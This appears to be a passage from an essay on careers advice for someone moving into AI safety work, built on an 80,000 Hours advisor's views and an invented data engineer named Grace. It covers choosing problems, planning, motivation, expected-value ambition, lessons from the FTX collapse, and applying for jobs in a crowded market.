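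Employers struggle to write adverts that avoid this problem. Ben West, who hires generalists, described the options in a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026). If employers invite anyone who can do a task to apply, they often end up testing applicants' confidence. If they ask for people who have already done the task, they exclude those who could learn. Asking trusted contacts for names works better, but West then hires only from his own circle. Banu's shortlists had the same limitation, because she drew them from people 80,000 Hours already knew.

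### Starting from a problem

Banu described several other mistakes that are not specific to AI safety. Suppose Grace, a data engineer at a bank, is thinking of moving into technical safety work. Grace is invented, as are the examples of how these mistakes might apply to her.

Grace might begin by searching for jobs that need her current skills. Banu tried to break people of this habit on her calls. Many people she knew had impactful careers unrelated to their degrees, and some qualified doctors had gone into AI safety research.

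On Hear This Idea, she explained how to start from a problem instead. You write a few sentences about what you think matters most and list what you are unsure about. You then compare problems by how many people or animals they affect and how much work others already do on them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she used spending to illustrate the second comparison. Climate change gets about a tenth of what the US spends on welfare, and pandemic prevention gets about a tenth of what climate change gets.

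Next, you ask what is holding back progress on the most important problems and which careers might help. The list of careers will be long, and personal fit is one of the main ways to choose from it. Banu left fit until this stage partly because most careers advice already tells people to find work they love. She accepted that projects within one problem also vary enormously, so ranking the problems is only a first step.

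If Grace decides that AI risk matters most, she should find out what safety teams lack before asking where a data engineer would fit. They might need someone to build tools for comparing experiments or to manage a team, and she wouldn't find those roles by searching for data engineering jobs. She might instead decide that pandemics matter more, which would be better to learn before she spends a year studying machine learning.

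### Skills, time and plans

Banu often told people in consulting and other corporate jobs that their skills were more useful than they realised. She thought this was especially true of people with few connections to effective altruism. She mainly had policy and operations work in mind, but Grace could underestimate her skills in the same way. If she has spent two years managing four engineers, a safety team that is short of supervisors may value that more than another online course. She would still need to learn how to judge an experiment, which she hasn't learned at the bank.

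People in demanding jobs also leave themselves no time to think about a change. Banu remembered having no headspace for big questions, let alone job applications, while she was a consultant. She suggested taking some leave, setting goals with friends or finding another way to commit to making time. A week off would give Grace roughly enough time for the first two steps on the ladder of tests, the reading and the conversations.

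Another mistake is to treat a career plan as a timetable. Banu said that people imagine they have to decide what they will do each year of their lives to become, say, prime minister. She thought it was much more useful to identify your main uncertainties and work out how to reduce them. The plan should end in practical next steps, but they needn't reach far into the future. It should also include a Plan B and a Plan Z to fall back on.

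Grace's plan could fit on one page. She doesn't know whether she would enjoy debugging models, so she will spend two weekends trying. She doesn't know whether anyone would hire her without research experience, so she will ask two people who hire engineers. Her Plan Z is to stay at the bank. A detailed ten-year schedule would take longer to write and would probably be out of date within a year, because AI is changing the work so quickly.

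### Motivation and health

Another mistake is worrying too early about motivation. Besides her point about colleagues and deadlines, Banu noted that few jobs in any field involve meeting the people you help. On Hear This Idea, she distinguished between what gets someone through the day and what guides their career. She didn't mind if people working on AI safety were mostly trying to impress their boss, but she thought someone who only wanted a fun job would be unlikely to keep choosing useful work for decades. So Grace needn't feel inspired every morning, but she should check from time to time that she still cares about the problem.

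Banu also drew on Hutchinson's point that if you find it hard to get motivated about an important problem, other people probably do too, so it may be neglected. This argument is less persuasive for AI safety today, when a single job can attract hundreds of applicants.

Banu told advisees who were struggling with their mental health to make it their priority. She stressed that the advisors were not counsellors, but thought it could help to hear this from an outsider, because people often feel selfish about looking after themselves. Pushing on regardless is counterproductive even for someone who cares only about doing good. Hutchinson added that taking an easy year is perfectly reasonable in a 50-year career.

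People who expect dangerous AI within a few years may not find Hutchinson's comparison convincing, because they don't think they have 50 years. Banu's argument still applies to them, since someone who burns out in the first year will be little help in the second. If months of studying after work are making Grace ill, she should stop and get help, even if she thinks the problem is urgent.

### Taking the advice as gospel

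In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, Banu warned people early in their careers not to treat the organisation's advice as "gospel". She thought they were more tempted to do this than older people, who had considered more sources and formed their own views. She suggested trying things to see what works. As a student, she ran a CV-writing class at a homeless drop-in centre. She was terrible at it, and one person came, but she felt that attempts like this had taught her how complicated some problems are and how much she didn't know.

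Grace could apply this by talking to people who disagree with 80,000 Hours, for example about whether safety researchers should work at the companies building the most powerful AI. Banu said the organisation tried not to change its advice too quickly, because people commit to careers for decades. Within a year of the interview's release, 80,000 Hours had to withdraw one of its best-known success stories.

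### The advice to be ambitious

Banu encouraged people who want to do good to aim high. On Hear This Idea, she suggested imagining how each possible career would look if it went extremely well, and giving that outcome a lot of weight when choosing, as long as failure would still leave them with useful skills and the chance to try something else. She added that they should rule out projects that could make the world a lot worse.

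The argument relies on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious*, an article by Benjamin Todd that Banu recommended, compares a 10% chance of saving 200 lives with a 90% chance of saving 10. The first saves 20 lives on average and the second saves nine, so the long shot is better. Gambling makes more sense for helping others than for personal goals, because the 200th life saved matters as much as the first, while a person's second million pounds improves their life much less than their first million.

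This reasoning can give bad answers when the probabilities are tiny. In Clearer Thinking's *Ambition and expected value at extremes* (2022), Banu discussed Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to cause an astronomical amount of suffering if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but the stranger can keep increasing the amount of suffering until, even multiplied by a minuscule probability, it seems large enough that you should hand over the wallet. Banu said one practical answer was to ignore probabilities below some minimum, though she wasn't sure how to justify it.

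The host, Spencer Greenberg, was happy to use expected value for career choices if the chance of success was at least about 1% and the person would get other opportunities. Grace probably meets both conditions. If she spends a year trying to get into AI safety and fails, she can carry on in banking.

Banu admitted that it can be hard to find projects with only good outcomes when the stakes are high. In AI safety, for example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more profitable and speed up the race to build stronger models. Grace can't avoid every project with a possible downside, so she should ask people outside the project, including critics, what could go badly wrong.

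### What changed after FTX

In February 2022, Banu's examples of successful ambition included Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made billions through "earning to give", or taking highly paid work to donate the money. She suggested that others who put their minds to it might become billionaires too. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hutchinson also described Bankman-Fried's career as a risky choice that had turned out very well.

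This was weak evidence even before FTX collapsed, because one success doesn't show how many people tried and failed. *Be more ambitious* now opens with a warning about this kind of overconfidence. More than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball expected to turn professional, but only 2% did.

The collapse also showed that Banu's rule about harm, though sensible, is hard to follow. FTX's failure hurt customers and employees who had relied on the company. People who didn't know what was happening inside FTX couldn't apply the rule, and could easily have thought that if the company failed, Bankman-Fried would lose a fortune and the world would be no worse off.

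According to 80,000 Hours' *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022), the organisation first removed passages that presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example, but left some mentions for transparency. It later removed links to his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, which it had recommended as an employer and a source of grants.

In May 2023, 80,000 Hours published a longer list of changes. It told readers to limit the downsides for themselves and the world before pursuing a big success, and not to do things that seem clearly wrong for the sake of a greater good. It also used Bankman-Fried as a negative example and began checking its case studies more carefully. It moved founding a new project from its priority paths to a list of especially competitive careers, partly because there was less funding. Todd and two colleagues made the changes with input from the rest of the team. Banu herself responded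 with a Twitter thread about FTX and the harm it had caused.

These changes were mostly in emphasis. An earlier version of *Be more ambitious* had already told readers to modify or drop options that might do serious harm, and Banu had said much the same. The current article still argues that people who want to do good are more often underconfident than overconfident. It offers this as an impression, which may be skewed if people who ask for careers advice are unusually unsure of themselves.

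### Applying in a crowded job market

The encouragement to apply is harder to follow now that AI safety jobs attract so many applicants. One organisation reported 670 applications for a single special projects post in 2026.

Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, described six months of trying to get noticed. She almost completed two unpaid projects for AI safety organisations, took courses, went to events and redesigned her portfolio, while doing paid work to support herself. She had promising leads but no paid contract. One commenter wondered whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Another argued that if generalists were in such demand, they wouldn't have to work for months without pay.

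Suppose Grace spends ten hours on each of 20 applications. If she has a 3% chance each time and the results are independent, she has about a 46% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.97²⁰). If her chance each time is only one in 600, her chance of at least one offer is about 3%, and she will almost certainly have wasted 200 hours. The results also won't be fully independent, because the same gap in her CV could get every application rejected.

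Grace's true chance depends on how she compares with the serious candidates. If only 20 of the 600 applicants could do the job and she is one of them, her chance is closer to one in 20. But the operations candidate misjudged this same comparison. An experienced engineer on a safety team could probably give Grace a better estimate after looking at her CV and some of her code.

More applications can help even in a crowded field. The best person for a job may be among those who ruled themselves out. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that employers who find several strong candidates may remember the ones they don't hire for later, or even create jobs for them sooner. Hutchinson added that employers often recommend runners-up to others in the field. Employers are less likely to create extra jobs now that teams lack supervisors, but a recommendation is probably worth more because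 employers rely so heavily on references.

This is a good reason for Grace to apply if she meets the main requirements but doubts herself. It doesn't justify everyone applying for everything, because employers would spend time on weak applications that they could spend on better ones. Banu herself encouraged particular people to apply for jobs she thought would suit them.

Grace should therefore start with about five jobs that suit her well and keep working at the bank. If none leads to an interview, she should build stronger evidence of her skills before applying again. People often told Marais to write in public, but West thought it was usually better to demonstrate success in the work you want to do. For Grace, that could mean building a tool that a safety team uses.
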